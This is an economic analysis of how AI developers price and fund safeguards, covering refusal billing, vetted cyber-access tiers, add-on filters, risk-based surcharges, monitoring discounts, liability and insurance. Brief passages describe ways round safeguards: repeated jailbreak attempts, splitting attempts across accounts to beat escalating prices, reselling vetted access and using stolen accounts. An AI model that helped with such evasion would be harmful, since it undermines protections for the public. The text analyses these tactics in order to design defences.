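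Unlike a broadcaster's advertisements, safeguards cost money rather than earn it, so a provider has no comparable reason to add friction for the customers who stay, but it may have a reason to charge them more. If the most price-sensitive customers leave and elasticity among the rest is 2.2 instead of 2.5, the most profitable price in the model rises from $10 to $11. Anderson and Gans point to a similar pattern in medicine, where a 1992 study by Grabowski and Vernon found that branded drug prices tended to rise more when more generic versions entered the market. One explanation is that the patients who stayed with the brand cared less about price.

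They also consider viewers who block the advertisements but still pay a subscription. These viewers are closer to customers who switch off a safeguard and stay. When few viewers do this, the broadcaster shows more advertisements and lowers the subscription fee, and when most do, it shows fewer and raises the fee. The viewers who don't block advertisements may therefore see more of them but pay a lower fee, or the reverse.

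Ad blocking on websites shows another way that avoidance can hurt people who don't take part. In *The effect of ad blocking on website traffic and quality* (2018), Shiller, Waldfogel and Ryan found that each extra percentage point of visitors who blocked ads reduced a site's traffic by 0.67% over 35 months. The affected sites also published less over time, which leaves every visitor with less to read. An earlier version, *Will Ad Blocking Break the Internet?* (2017), reports that sites with more ad blocking were not already on a different trend before blocking began, which makes it more likely that the blocking caused the decline.

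If another 10% of a site's visitors block advertisements, its traffic falls by about 6.7% and a tenth of the remaining visits earn nothing, so advertising revenue falls by about 16%.

Customers who decline a safety charge reduce funding for the work it supports, but they may notice no change in the model they use. A provider that cuts safety research may therefore lose no customers, whereas a website that publishes less loses readers, which gives its owner a reason to act. Much of the added risk from cutting safety research falls on people who never bought anything from the provider.

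## Pricing models for safeguards

A provider can spread the cost of a safeguard over all its customers, sell the safeguard as an optional extra, or charge more for requests that trigger it. It can also sell vetted customers a version with fewer safeguards, or give customers something in return for accepting monitoring. A single price that includes the safeguards raises the most money and is the hardest to avoid, but it leaves some professionals with a model that refuses much of their work. A less restricted version for vetted customers helps those professionals, and as long as it costs no more than the standard version, the provider doesn't profit from excessive restrictions. Higher prices for requests that trigger a safeguard would fall mostly on honest researchers.

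### One price with safeguards included

Anthropic and OpenAI include their standard safeguards in the price of a model. An office that uses the model only to summarize invoices therefore helps pay for the classifier that checks chemists' questions. Customers can't lower their bills by declining a safeguard, so those who want to avoid it have to evade it or stop using the model.

Customers who pay by the token may still pay for an answer they never get. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* sets out the rules for Claude. If a classifier blocks a request before the model has written anything, the charge depends on what the classifier suspects:

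- Anthropic charges for the input if the classifier suspects biological harm, help with building a competing AI model, or an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning.
- It charges nothing if the classifier suspects cyber harm or another violation of its usage policy.

If the classifier stops the model partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and for the output so far, whatever the subject.

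Anthropic says it charges for refusals in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it does so only in categories where it has measured few false alarms. Charging in two of the three categories also protects its business, since competitors can use a model's help or its reasoning to build their own models.

A customer can have a refused request passed automatically to a weaker model, at that model's price. Claude Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that can take over, costs $5 and $25, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. For 1,000 requests, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of answer, a customer would pay:

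| What happens | Charge for Fable 5.1 | Charge for Opus 4.8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable answers | $70 | – | $70 |
| A cyber classifier blocks Fable at the start, and Opus answers | $0 | $35 | $35 |
| A biology classifier blocks Fable at the start, and Opus answers | $20 | $35 | $55 |
| A classifier stops Fable halfway, and Opus starts again | $45 | $35 | $80 |

In the last row, the customer pays $10 more than for a complete Fable answer and gets a weaker answer. This happens only when the customer receives each answer all at once. If the text arrives as the model writes it, Opus continues where Fable stopped.

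Switching models during a long conversation would add another cost. Providers charge less for text a model has already processed and stored, but models don't share stored text, so the customer would have to pay to store the conversation again. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund for this. On Opus 4.8, storing a 100,000-token conversation costs about 63 cents and rereading it costs 5 cents, so the refund saves about 58 cents.

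After an automatic switch, Anthropic sends later messages in that conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. This keeps the customer from paying for repeated refusals, but harmless follow-up questions also get weaker answers.

Anthropic earns half as much when Opus answers in place of Fable after a cyber refusal, so it has a reason to reduce false alarms. At the launch of Fable 5, it said it expected fewer harmless requests to trigger a switch over time, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic also said that Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer unnecessary blocks than Fable 5.1 in early tests, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

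But Anthropic would recover the same revenue by letting dangerous requests through, so the billing rule doesn't by itself reward accuracy. If Anthropic charges for refusals, it has less to gain from either fixing false alarms or loosening the classifier. In biology, for example, it still collects $55 of the $70.

### Claude's access tiers

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Business Today and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable's safeguards block most cybersecurity tasks, according to Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. Only vetted security professionals and life scientists can use Mythos, so they avoid some of the friction by proving who they are rather than paying more.

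Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security work. The middle level covers penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, writing code that exploits flaws | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
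| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

The lowest level can be quick to get. One security researcher writing in AppSec Santa (2026) describes being blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon.

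Higher access levels require much more. A small penetration testing firm without a recognized accreditation or similar credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with security certifications, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference. It must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

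Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* described an earlier version of the program as free, but applying still takes staff time. If an application takes 40 hours at $100 an hour, the $4,000 cost equals two and a half months of model use for a firm that spends $1,600 a month, and less than a day of use for one that spends $160,000 a month. A new firm may not qualify no matter how much time it spends applying.

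Anthropic may not approve an organization even if its work is honest. It says it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It also considers whether somebody could compel an organization to hand over its access.

A vetted firm could undermine the system by reselling its access. Anthropic therefore requires separate approval before a firm uses the program to serve its own clients, and it doesn't yet accept products that let clients prompt the model themselves.

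### OpenAI's vetted cyber access

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI offered its cyber tools to a wider range of verified users than Anthropic, which was limiting Mythos Preview to about 40 organizations. Anthropic has since opened its lowest level to individuals, while OpenAI has kept its strongest cyber model limited to a small group.

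OpenAI's Daybreak program has two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general models for defensive work such as reviewing code and analyzing malware, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Daybreak Red also covers offensive work and includes models that OpenAI has trained specially for security.

OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk, and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Users at both levels must accept continuous monitoring and a binding agreement, according to *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*.

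Daybreak Blue makes little difference to the most restricted tasks. In a test of sensitive requests, such as ways around a login, the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5%, the Daybreak Blue version about 2%, and an older model that OpenAI had trained for security 57.3%. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports a similar gap on a benchmark for remote attacks. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue refused all of them. These tests don't cover routine defensive work, where Daybreak Blue may help more.

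Some researchers complain that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). These researchers have passed an identity check but still face most of the friction. Even some Daybreak Red customers have to wait for the newest model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released it to selected customers on November 5 and planned to add the others over the following weeks.

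### Whether a provider profits from its own restrictions

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI seems to charge more for a model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Cyber* lists prices of $12.50 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Park (2026), in *OpenAI’s Daybreak Cyber Makes Offensive AI a Premium Product Category*, puts this at 2.5 times the ordinary price, which implies ordinary prices of $5 and $30. That article appears to be machine-written, so the comparison needs some caution.

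A security firm that uses 100 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens a month would pay $1,600 for either Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. It would pay $2,750 for GPT-5.6 Cyber, compared with $1,100 at the implied ordinary price.

Now imagine that the provider first sells this firm an unrestricted model at the ordinary price. It then adds a filter and moves the firm to a vetted tier. Let q be the number of units the firm buys, d the premium per unit, m the extra cost of monitoring each unit, and V the one-time cost of vetting. The provider gains

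q × (d − m) − V

If vetting costs $1,000 and monitoring costs $100 a month, a provider charging the OpenAI prices above gains $550 in the first month and $1,550 in each later month. At Anthropic's equal prices, the provider loses $1,100 in the first month and $100 in each later month.

A premium can therefore reward a provider for restricting its ordinary model more than safety requires. For example, a filter that also blocked harmless network maintenance would push more customers into the expensive tier. Competition limits this incentive because some customers would switch providers instead. Part of OpenAI's premium may cover the special training of GPT-5.6 Cyber, so the price doesn't show that OpenAI profits from its restrictions.

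If prices are equal, the provider benefits from the tier only if it keeps a customer who would otherwise leave or leads one to use the model more. This gives the provider a better reason to offer tiers. For example, Anthropic can keep strict safeguards on Fable and lose fewer security firms, because those firms can apply for Mythos.

### Filters sold separately

Some cloud companies sell filters as a separate service, as Amazon does with Bedrock Guardrails. A firm that builds an application on a hosted model chooses which checks to run and pays for them by the amount of text they process, on top of the model's price. The firm can decline the filters, but any safeguards the developer built into the model still apply.

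Firms have good reasons to buy some of these filters. A bank doesn't want its customer service chatbot to insult people or reveal account numbers. It has much less reason to pay for a filter that protects strangers from a cyberattack. Anyone who builds an application for fraud will leave the filter out.

A filter's price matters most to users of cheap models. Suppose a filter costs 60 cents per million tokens, roughly what Amazon's content filters cost at the end of 2024. Checking output would add 1.5% to the price of Fable 5.2, which charges $40 per million tokens, and 69% to the price of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which charges $0.87. Firms that choose an open-weight model to save money therefore have the strongest reason to decline the filter, even though they may have no other classifier.

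Developers might not use a safety filter even if it were free. Google's adjustable Gemini filters appear to cost nothing extra, but developers have to turn them on.

A cloud company that sells filters has a reason to keep improving them as long as customers buy them. But it might also leave the free protections weak to make the paid ones look more useful. The revenue goes to the cloud company, which may do little safety research, and the model's developer receives none of it.

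### Prices that rise with risk

Michael Dempsey's *Risk Tokens* proposes that providers answer risky requests at a higher price instead of refusing them. A classifier would rate the risk of the prompt and the answer, and the provider would multiply its ordinary price based on that rating. A question about how proteins fold would cost the usual amount, while one about making a toxin would cost far more. The price would also rise with each risky or failed request, so someone probing the safeguards would pay more for each new attempt.

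Dempsey also describes a more ambitious version that would look inside the model. Researchers can sometimes trace which concepts a model uses while it works on an answer, and the price would rise as the model moved into dangerous subjects. In simplified form, the price would be

base price × risk of the prompt × risk of the internal steps × risk of the answer

Tracing even a short prompt took people a few hours when he wrote, so this version was far from practical. The simpler version needs only a classifier and a billing system.

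He compares the idea to Bitcoin, where an attack would take so much computing power that it isn't worth the cost. The comparison is weak, because an attacker on Bitcoin has to keep outspending the rest of the network, whereas somebody who wants a dangerous recipe needs only one good answer. His other example, the Solana network, fits better. Its fees were so low that people flooded it with spam, and a modest price can discourage that kind of repeated abuse.

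Dempsey says successful jailbreaks often take 50 to 500 attempts and cost only a few dollars. He wants to raise that to hundreds or thousands. At Fable 5.1's price, 300 refused prompts of 2,000 tokens each cost $6 if Anthropic bills every one. If each attempt cost 3% more than the last, the total would be

$0.02 × (1.03^300 − 1) / 0.03 ≈ $4,700

But an attacker who split the attempts across ten accounts, with 30 on each, would pay about $9.50 in total. Rising prices therefore work only if the provider can tell when accounts belong to the same person, which requires the identity checks that pricing was supposed to make less necessary.

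Wrongly flagged researchers would pay most of the extra charges. In the earlier example of a classifier with a 0.1% false alarm rate, over 99% of the flagged requests were honest. If a virologist sends 1,000 flagged requests a month, a tenfold price would raise her bill from $70 to $700. If the price instead rose by 3% with each flagged request, the 200th would cost about $25 and the 400th more than $9,000. The provider would have to reset the price regularly, and a patient attacker could wait for the reset.

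Dempsey suggests allowances and grants so that poorer researchers don't lose access. Someone would have to check applicants' identity and work to decide who qualifies. Anthropic and OpenAI already make these checks for their access tiers, but without the surcharge.

Flat subscriptions are another obstacle, as Dempsey acknowledges, because subscribers don't pay for each request. A provider could instead deduct more from a subscriber's allowance for a risky question. Anthropic already limits how much of their weekly allowance some subscribers can use on Fable and Mythos, and lets them buy credits after that. But a nurse who asked about overdoses would then have less allowance left for other questions, and might not know why.

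The higher prices would do little to deter well-funded attackers. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, cost $1.2 million and covered 948 potential issues, or about $1,270 per issue. Even at ten times the price, a gang that expects a ransom of several million dollars could afford to look for flaws this way. A thief using a stolen account would leave the account's owner to pay.

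Charging for the full expected harm would not solve this either, because hardly any honest researchers could pay the price, while a hostile government could. Suppose one in 1,000 dangerous requests leads to $1 billion of damage. About 0.9% of the flagged requests in the example are dangerous, so the provider would have to charge roughly $9,000 per flagged request.

The surcharge would not fund much safety work either. In the same example, the classifier flags 1,009 requests in a million. If each costs ten times the usual 7 cents and users keep sending them, revenue rises by only 0.9%. The provider would also earn more from a dangerous request than from a safe one, giving it a reason to answer rather than refuse. Reserving the surcharge for safety research would help, but the research budget would then grow with misuse.

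Anthropic's charge for certain refused requests is a mild version of risk pricing. Anthropic doesn't multiply the price or sell dangerous answers, and it exempts cyber refusals from the charge. This approach fits Dempsey's comparison with spam better than his larger aim of pricing people out of building weapons.

### Discounts for accepting monitoring

A provider can also offer discounts to customers who accept less privacy. OpenRouter gives a discount to users who share their prompts for research on how people use models. A provider could offer a similar discount to users who agree to safety monitoring.

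Unlike the other pricing models, a discount costs the provider money. Suppose 1,000 customers each pay $100 a month, and the provider offers 10% off to those who let it keep and search their records. If 600 accept, monthly revenue falls by $6,000, or 6%. The provider can search the records of 60% of its customers, but the few who plan to misuse the AI model have probably declined the discount. The monitoring would still catch someone who steals an account from a customer who accepted.

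A cash discount may also save customers less than it appears to, because the provider could raise its ordinary price to recover the lost revenue. Customers who don't share their data would then pay the difference, so a hospital or law firm that can't legally share its records would pay more than a competitor with fewer obligations.

A provider gets better protection if it rewards users who accept monitoring with access to restricted capabilities instead of cash. Anthropic requires data retention from members of its Cyber Verification Program, so an ordinary applicant can't use Mythos's advanced cyber capabilities without leaving a record. Someone planning an attack can decline the monitoring, but is then limited to Fable with its safeguards. Some members on Google's cloud also have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic separately for each model and region they use.

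Anthropic has gradually relaxed this condition. Its earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organizations with zero data retention. By July 2026, they could join by using a separate workspace where Anthropic stored their data. Since October, organizations with an exemption from the retention rules for Fable or Mythos can use the program internally without storing data. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers store the records themselves, which should make the monitoring easier to accept and reduce the need for exemptions.

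Customers will probably accept monitoring more readily if the provider doesn't train models on their data. OpenAI told Daybreak customers that they can continue to opt out of such training, according to The Vanguard USA. A security firm that opts out can let OpenAI look for misuse without teaching a future model how its staff find flaws.

### The five models compared

The scores below are judgments about each pricing model on its own, although providers can combine them. Mythos 5.2, for example, is an access tier that also requires monitoring by default, and its price includes whatever safeguards remain.

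| Model | Money raised | Ease of avoidance | Fairness to legitimate users | Provider's incentive to keep the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price with safeguards included | High: every paying customer contributes | Low: customers have to evade the safeguard or leave | Medium: the cost is small for each customer, but a few professions get most of the refusals | Medium: false alarms and correct refusals both reduce revenue |
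| Access tiers | Low at equal prices, medium with a premium | Medium: vetted users avoid some safeguards with permission, and others may try fraud or resale | High for established firms, lower for new ones and individuals | High: the provider can keep strict safeguards for the public and lose fewer professionals |
| Filters sold separately | Low: the cloud company gets the money | High: customers simply don't buy the filter | Medium: users avoid unwanted filters, but other people lose protection | Medium: the seller keeps the filters that customers want |
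| Prices that rise with risk | Low: classifiers flag few requests | High for attackers with money or several accounts | Low: honest researchers pay most of the surcharge | Low: dangerous requests become the most profitable |
| Discounts for accepting monitoring | Negative for cash discounts, about zero when access is the reward | High for cash discounts, low when access depends on monitoring | Medium: customers with duties of confidentiality pay more or lose access | Low for cash discounts, high when monitoring lets the provider sell a restricted capability |

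## Which kinds of safety customers will pay for

Customers want models that make fewer errors, leak less data and expose them to fewer lawsuits, so usage revenue can fund work on these problems without a special arrangement. Work to prevent mass misuse or loss of control mainly protects people who aren't customers, and customers help fund it mostly when it also improves the product. Courts and insurers can give developers a financial reason to prevent harm to outsiders, but that reason weakens when the potential damage exceeds what a developer could pay.

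### Harms to the buyer and harms to others

On a purely financial view, the most a buyer should pay for a safeguard is the loss it expects to avoid:

reduction in the chance of harm × damage × buyer's share of the damage

Suppose a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a $10 million accident from 3% to 1%. This reduces expected damage by $200,000 a year. A buyer that would bear all the damage should pay up to $200,000 a year for the safeguard, but one that would bear 5% of it should pay at most $10,000.

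| Harm | Who bears most of it | The buyer's reason to pay |
|---|---|---|
| A model invents a figure in an audit | The buyer | Strong: it must redo the work and may lose a client |
| A model leaks a client's file | The buyer and its client | Strong where the client can sue or leave |
| A shop's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice | The customer, and the shop if the customer sues | Depends on the law and the bad publicity |
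| Criminals use the same model to attack other companies | Strangers | Weak, unless the buyer fears being a target |
| Developers lose control of an AI system | Potentially everyone | Very weak: one buyer's payment hardly changes the risk |

Buyers can also benefit from the kind of safety in the last row without paying for it. If a developer learns how to keep a dangerous model under control, a firm that left for a cheaper provider is safer too. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the economist and minister Andrew Leigh traces underinvestment in preventing human extinction partly to this problem. He also points to future generations, who would benefit from prevention but can't pay for it today.

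Some safeguards protect both customers and strangers. For example, the retention rule for Claude Fable 5 was meant to catch thieves using a customer's account as well as attacks on strangers, but many customers thought it reduced their own privacy too much.

### A model of safety investment

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out how much safety a market would produce if only private harms counted. One provider sells a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency suffers reputational damage and may face a penalty. The provider suffers no direct loss but can charge more for a model with fewer accidents.

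Events happen in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over a fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The firms compete for customers.

Let n be the number of training examples the provider collects and k the number that a firm adds. A firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

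Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of accidents with hardly any safety training. The exponent β sets how quickly training reduces accidents. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general examples are less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own.

Let λ be the cost of one of the firm's examples and A the profit it loses when its unit cost rises by one dollar. If the provider hasn't already supplied enough training, the firm adds examples until the total reaches

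k + n^ρ = (β × b × A / λ)^(1 / (1 + β))

Suppose β is 1, each example costs a firm $1,000, and the firm's accident losses are $10 million divided by its total number of examples. The firm stops adding examples at 100, where its accident losses are $100,000 and one more example would save about the $1,000 it costs.

The provider can collect examples for only $100 each, but with ρ at 0.5, 625 of them are worth just 25 of the firm's own. If it supplies 625, the firm needs 75 more instead of 100 and saves $25,000. Bargaining then divides the benefit. When the firm pays a fixed sum on top of serving costs, the fee is

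serving cost + φ × (savings from AI − accident losses − firm's own safety spending)

where φ is the provider's bargaining power, between 0 and 1. With ten firms and φ at 0.5, the provider collects half of what its training saves them:

| | 625 examples | 2,500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's spending on training | $62,500 | $250,000 |
| Total saved by the ten firms | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Extra fees the provider collects | $125,000 | $250,000 |
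| Provider's profit from the training | $62,500 | $0 |
| Combined gain of provider and firms | $187,500 | $250,000 |

The provider chooses 625 examples because that number is most profitable for it, although 2,500 would be best for the provider and firms together. The firms would gain by jointly paying for more examples, but each bargains alone.

Tsoy argues for subsidies on this basis. If a government paid half the provider's cost per example, the provider would choose 2,500 examples, and taxes on the companies that benefit could cover part of the bill. But in this scenario the firms would still stop at a total of 100, so the subsidy would make the same level of safety cheaper without reducing accidents. Subsidizing half the cost of the firms' own examples would raise the total to about 141. A subsidy to the provider makes the final product safer only when the provider already supplies so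 much training that firms add none.

Competition generally leads the firms to invest more than would maximize their combined profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, and it ignores what they lose. If the ten firms' products are moderately similar (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), they invest twice as much as would maximize their combined profit. Adding competitors can still lower investment, because each firm then has less business to protect. With twenty firms instead of ten, each would stop at about 77 examples.

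A fee per token raises a firm's cost for every sale, so the firm loses business to rivals and gives up about $1.23 for each dollar the provider receives. The provider can then recover less of the value of its training and would collect about 413 examples instead of 625. Tsoy's alternative, a fixed sum plus the cost of serving, resembles an enterprise contract more than a $20 monthly subscription.

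Tsoy finds that competition from a rival or an open-weight model would lower a provider's fee but not change its investment, as long as the provider still makes a profit. This is encouraging for safety work that customers want. But Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful, so the analysis leaves out safety friction that could drive customers away.

Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become predictably rarer as training data grows. The results are therefore little evidence of whether a market would pay to prevent loss of control. They are also theoretical and include no data on what firms pay.

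### The claim that safety sells

Anthropic has long argued that its customers and its safety researchers want the same things. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that many early customers were businesses that cared a lot about models not behaving unpredictably or making up facts. Two years later, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he argued that enterprises want models that are easy to control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. If so, a business that pays for a reliable assistant also helps fund research on controlling much more capable systems.

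Evidence from buyers gives this some support. In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, Kahn (2025) interviewed Nick Johnston, who leads technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce. He said that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors. These customers were probably thinking mainly of their own patients' and clients' data.

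Kahn attributes Claude's success largely to better performance on business tasks, particularly coding. Figma, a design software company, chose Claude for a product that writes code but kept using OpenAI's and Google's models for other features. Claude also cost considerably more than rival models, and Kahn reports that most enterprises would pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy on essential tasks. Accuracy is therefore at least as likely as safety to explain why customers paid the higher price.

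A choice experiment could separate buyers' demand for their own protection from their demand for protecting others. Researchers could offer corporate buyers a standard model at $10 per million tokens and an equally capable one with an extra safeguard at $11. The safeguard would halve leaks of the buyer's own data for a randomly chosen half of the buyers, and halve successful attacks on strangers for the rest. If 60% of the first group and 15% of the second paid the extra dollar, the difference would show how much more buyers value their own protection. Real purchases would be better evidence than survey answers, because people can say they care about strangers without paying anything.

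Amodei has also admitted that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*. In a Fortune (2025) article, he describes "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and says Anthropic's safety work makes it harder to bear. If customers paid the full cost of that work, the pressure would ease.

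### Start-ups and cyber defense

Some companies sell safety as a product. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston describes several that his venture fund has backed. Lucid Computing gives organizations cryptographic proof of the country or region where an AI model is processing their data. Chimera Cybersecurity defends small businesses against attacks as they happen. Ralston compares this market to cybersecurity, which he values at $300 billion, and argues that philanthropy and regulation alone can't make safety work grow fast enough.

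Ralston profits if these companies succeed, but he acknowledges that purely profit-driven approaches are unlikely to solve threats to human existence from misaligned AI, or surveillance that entrenches authoritarian governments. The products he describes all solve a problem that the buyer already has.

AI labs are entering the same market with much larger budgets. In *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) expect cyber defense to become a major line of business for OpenAI and Anthropic. The co-founder of Modal, an AI infrastructure company, said his company had partly replaced expensive security consultants with AI models. The co-founder of Town, an AI assistant company, said continuous security monitoring used to cost too much to be worthwhile but no longer does.

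Those customers are willing to pay, but Dotan and colleagues say it isn't clear how much revenue the laboratories could earn this way. One founder told them that many of the flaws these tools find are in older systems. Spending could therefore rise while companies repair those systems and fall afterward. But companies are already moving security budgets from older software to AI tools, which suggests more lasting demand.

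Selling cyber defense funds safety research only if the developer chooses to spend the profit on it. These sales also give developers a reason to make models better at finding flaws, an ability attackers can also use. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) sees the widespread use of defensive AI as central to managing misuse. But a small hospital that can't afford the tools remains exposed, and software that blocks intruders doesn't prevent a developer from losing control of its own model.

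### Damage greater than a developer can pay

If developers had to compensate victims for all the harm their models cause, they would have a financial reason to prevent it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, points out that this incentive fails for the largest harms. His example is a cyberattack that uses an Anthropic model and does $5 trillion of damage, when Anthropic is worth $800 billion. The company would go bankrupt long before it had paid for all the damage, so liability for the rest would give it no further reason to be careful.

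Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, puts numbers on Ball's argument. He assumes that $400 billion in claims would already destroy the company, because much of its market value would disappear in a crisis. The developer's incentive to prevent the attack is then

chance of the attack × the smaller of the damage and what the company can lose

If the chance of the attack is 1 in 10,000, its expected cost is $500 million to society but only $40 million to the company. The company therefore has 8% of the incentive it should have.

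The company's safety spending would not fall as far short, because in Baker's model each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. Acting in its own interest, the company would spend $13.3 million, while $35.2 million would be best for society. Spending $13.3 million would still leave the public with an expected loss of more than $100 million.

A successful company also has more to lose. If Anthropic's value doubled and the possible damage stayed the same, its incentive would double to $80 million. Growth in usage revenue can therefore strengthen the motive for safety, provided that more capable models don't increase the possible damage just as fast. That damage is already very large. An AI system might help someone release a virus worse than COVID-19, which cost the United States $16 trillion according to an estimate cited by Oxford Law Blogs (2025).

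Competition can weaken the incentive further. Lawfare argues that the rewards for bringing a powerful model to market first encourage companies to underinvest in safety. If being first is worth $10 billion and a delay for testing lowers the chance of being first by one percentage point, the delay has an expected cost of $100 million. That is more than the $40 million incentive in Baker's example, though less than the $500 million that society stands to lose.

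Ordinary liability works better for smaller disasters. A developer worth $800 billion can pay for $10 billion in damage from a cyberattack, so the limit on its losses doesn't weaken its incentive to prevent one. But victims still have to show that the model contributed to the attack and that the developer is legally responsible.

### Changes to liability

Shifting liability from the firms that use an AI model to its developer may not change total safety investment. In Tsoy's model, investment stays the same because the developer charges the firms a higher fee for taking on some of their liability. Making the companies liable for harm that others previously paid for raises investment if extra training can prevent most of that harm. If it can't, the added cost mainly reduces profits, which can reduce investment too.

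Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that negligence law suits general-purpose AI models better than other liability rules because it is flexible and accounts for the benefits that risky activities bring to others. A developer pays under negligence only if it failed to take reasonable care. Negligence can also help with the limit on losses, since a developer that takes reasonable care avoids liability altogether.

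In Baker's example, a company that spends $13.3 million on safety still expects to lose $8.7 million from the remaining risk, for a total of $22 million. It would rather meet any standard of care that costs less than $22 million, so a court could raise its spending to nearly that amount, but not to the $35.2 million that would be best for society.

Oxford Law Blogs discusses a proposal to make frontier developers share any liability that one of them can't pay. OpenAI and Anthropic would then each have a financial reason to care about the other's precautions. This would let victims recover more, but a $5 trillion attack might bankrupt the other developers too.

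### Insurance

Insurance replaces the risk of a rare, large loss with a regular premium, which a developer can reduce by being safer. Suppose a policy covers $10 billion of damage and the yearly chance of a claim for the full amount is 1 in 1,000. The premium must average at least $10 million a year to cover expected claims. A developer that cuts the chance to 1 in 5,000 could save $8 million a year, even if no accident happens.

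Insurers also have their own reasons to demand those precautions. LawAI, a legal research organization, argues that insurers act as private regulators because lower risks let them offer cheaper policies and pay fewer claims. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and use devices to record how people drive. An AI insurer could inspect a developer's safeguards and charge more if customers often switched them off.

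Stout warns that independent organizations that verify AI safety have a conflict of interest, because the companies they assess pay them. Credit rating agencies have had the same problem. Clients pay insurers too, but an insurer loses its own money if it overlooks a danger, so it has a stronger reason to inspect carefully.

The difficulty is again the size of the worst harms. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* says insurers can't currently offer liability cover for extreme AI damage, and proposes catastrophe bonds instead. Investors in such a bond receive interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The interest rate would rise with the risk, so a safer developer could pay less for this protection.

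Catastrophe bonds would cover losses only up to the amount investors put in. For Ball's $5 trillion attack, a premium that covered just the expected loss would be $500 million a year at Baker's odds. Anthropic could easily afford that, since it is about 0.7% of the company's annual revenue at its third-quarter 2026 pace. But somebody would also have to hold $5 trillion ready to pay the claim. The company's own expected loss from the attack is only $40 million, so it would have little reason to buy such a policy unless the law required it.

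### Safety grades and revenue

If customers rewarded safety, safer companies might earn more. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers a way to compare how safe companies are. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and seven outside experts graded it using 37 indicators in six areas. Overall scores run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

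| Company | Overall grade | Score | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

In early September, Dotan and colleagues put annualized revenue at more than $65 billion for Anthropic and more than $40 billion for OpenAI, so the company with the higher grade also had more revenue. But on September 29, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, which would erase Anthropic's lead. Comparing all nine companies is even harder because Google, Meta and Alibaba earn most of their money from other businesses.

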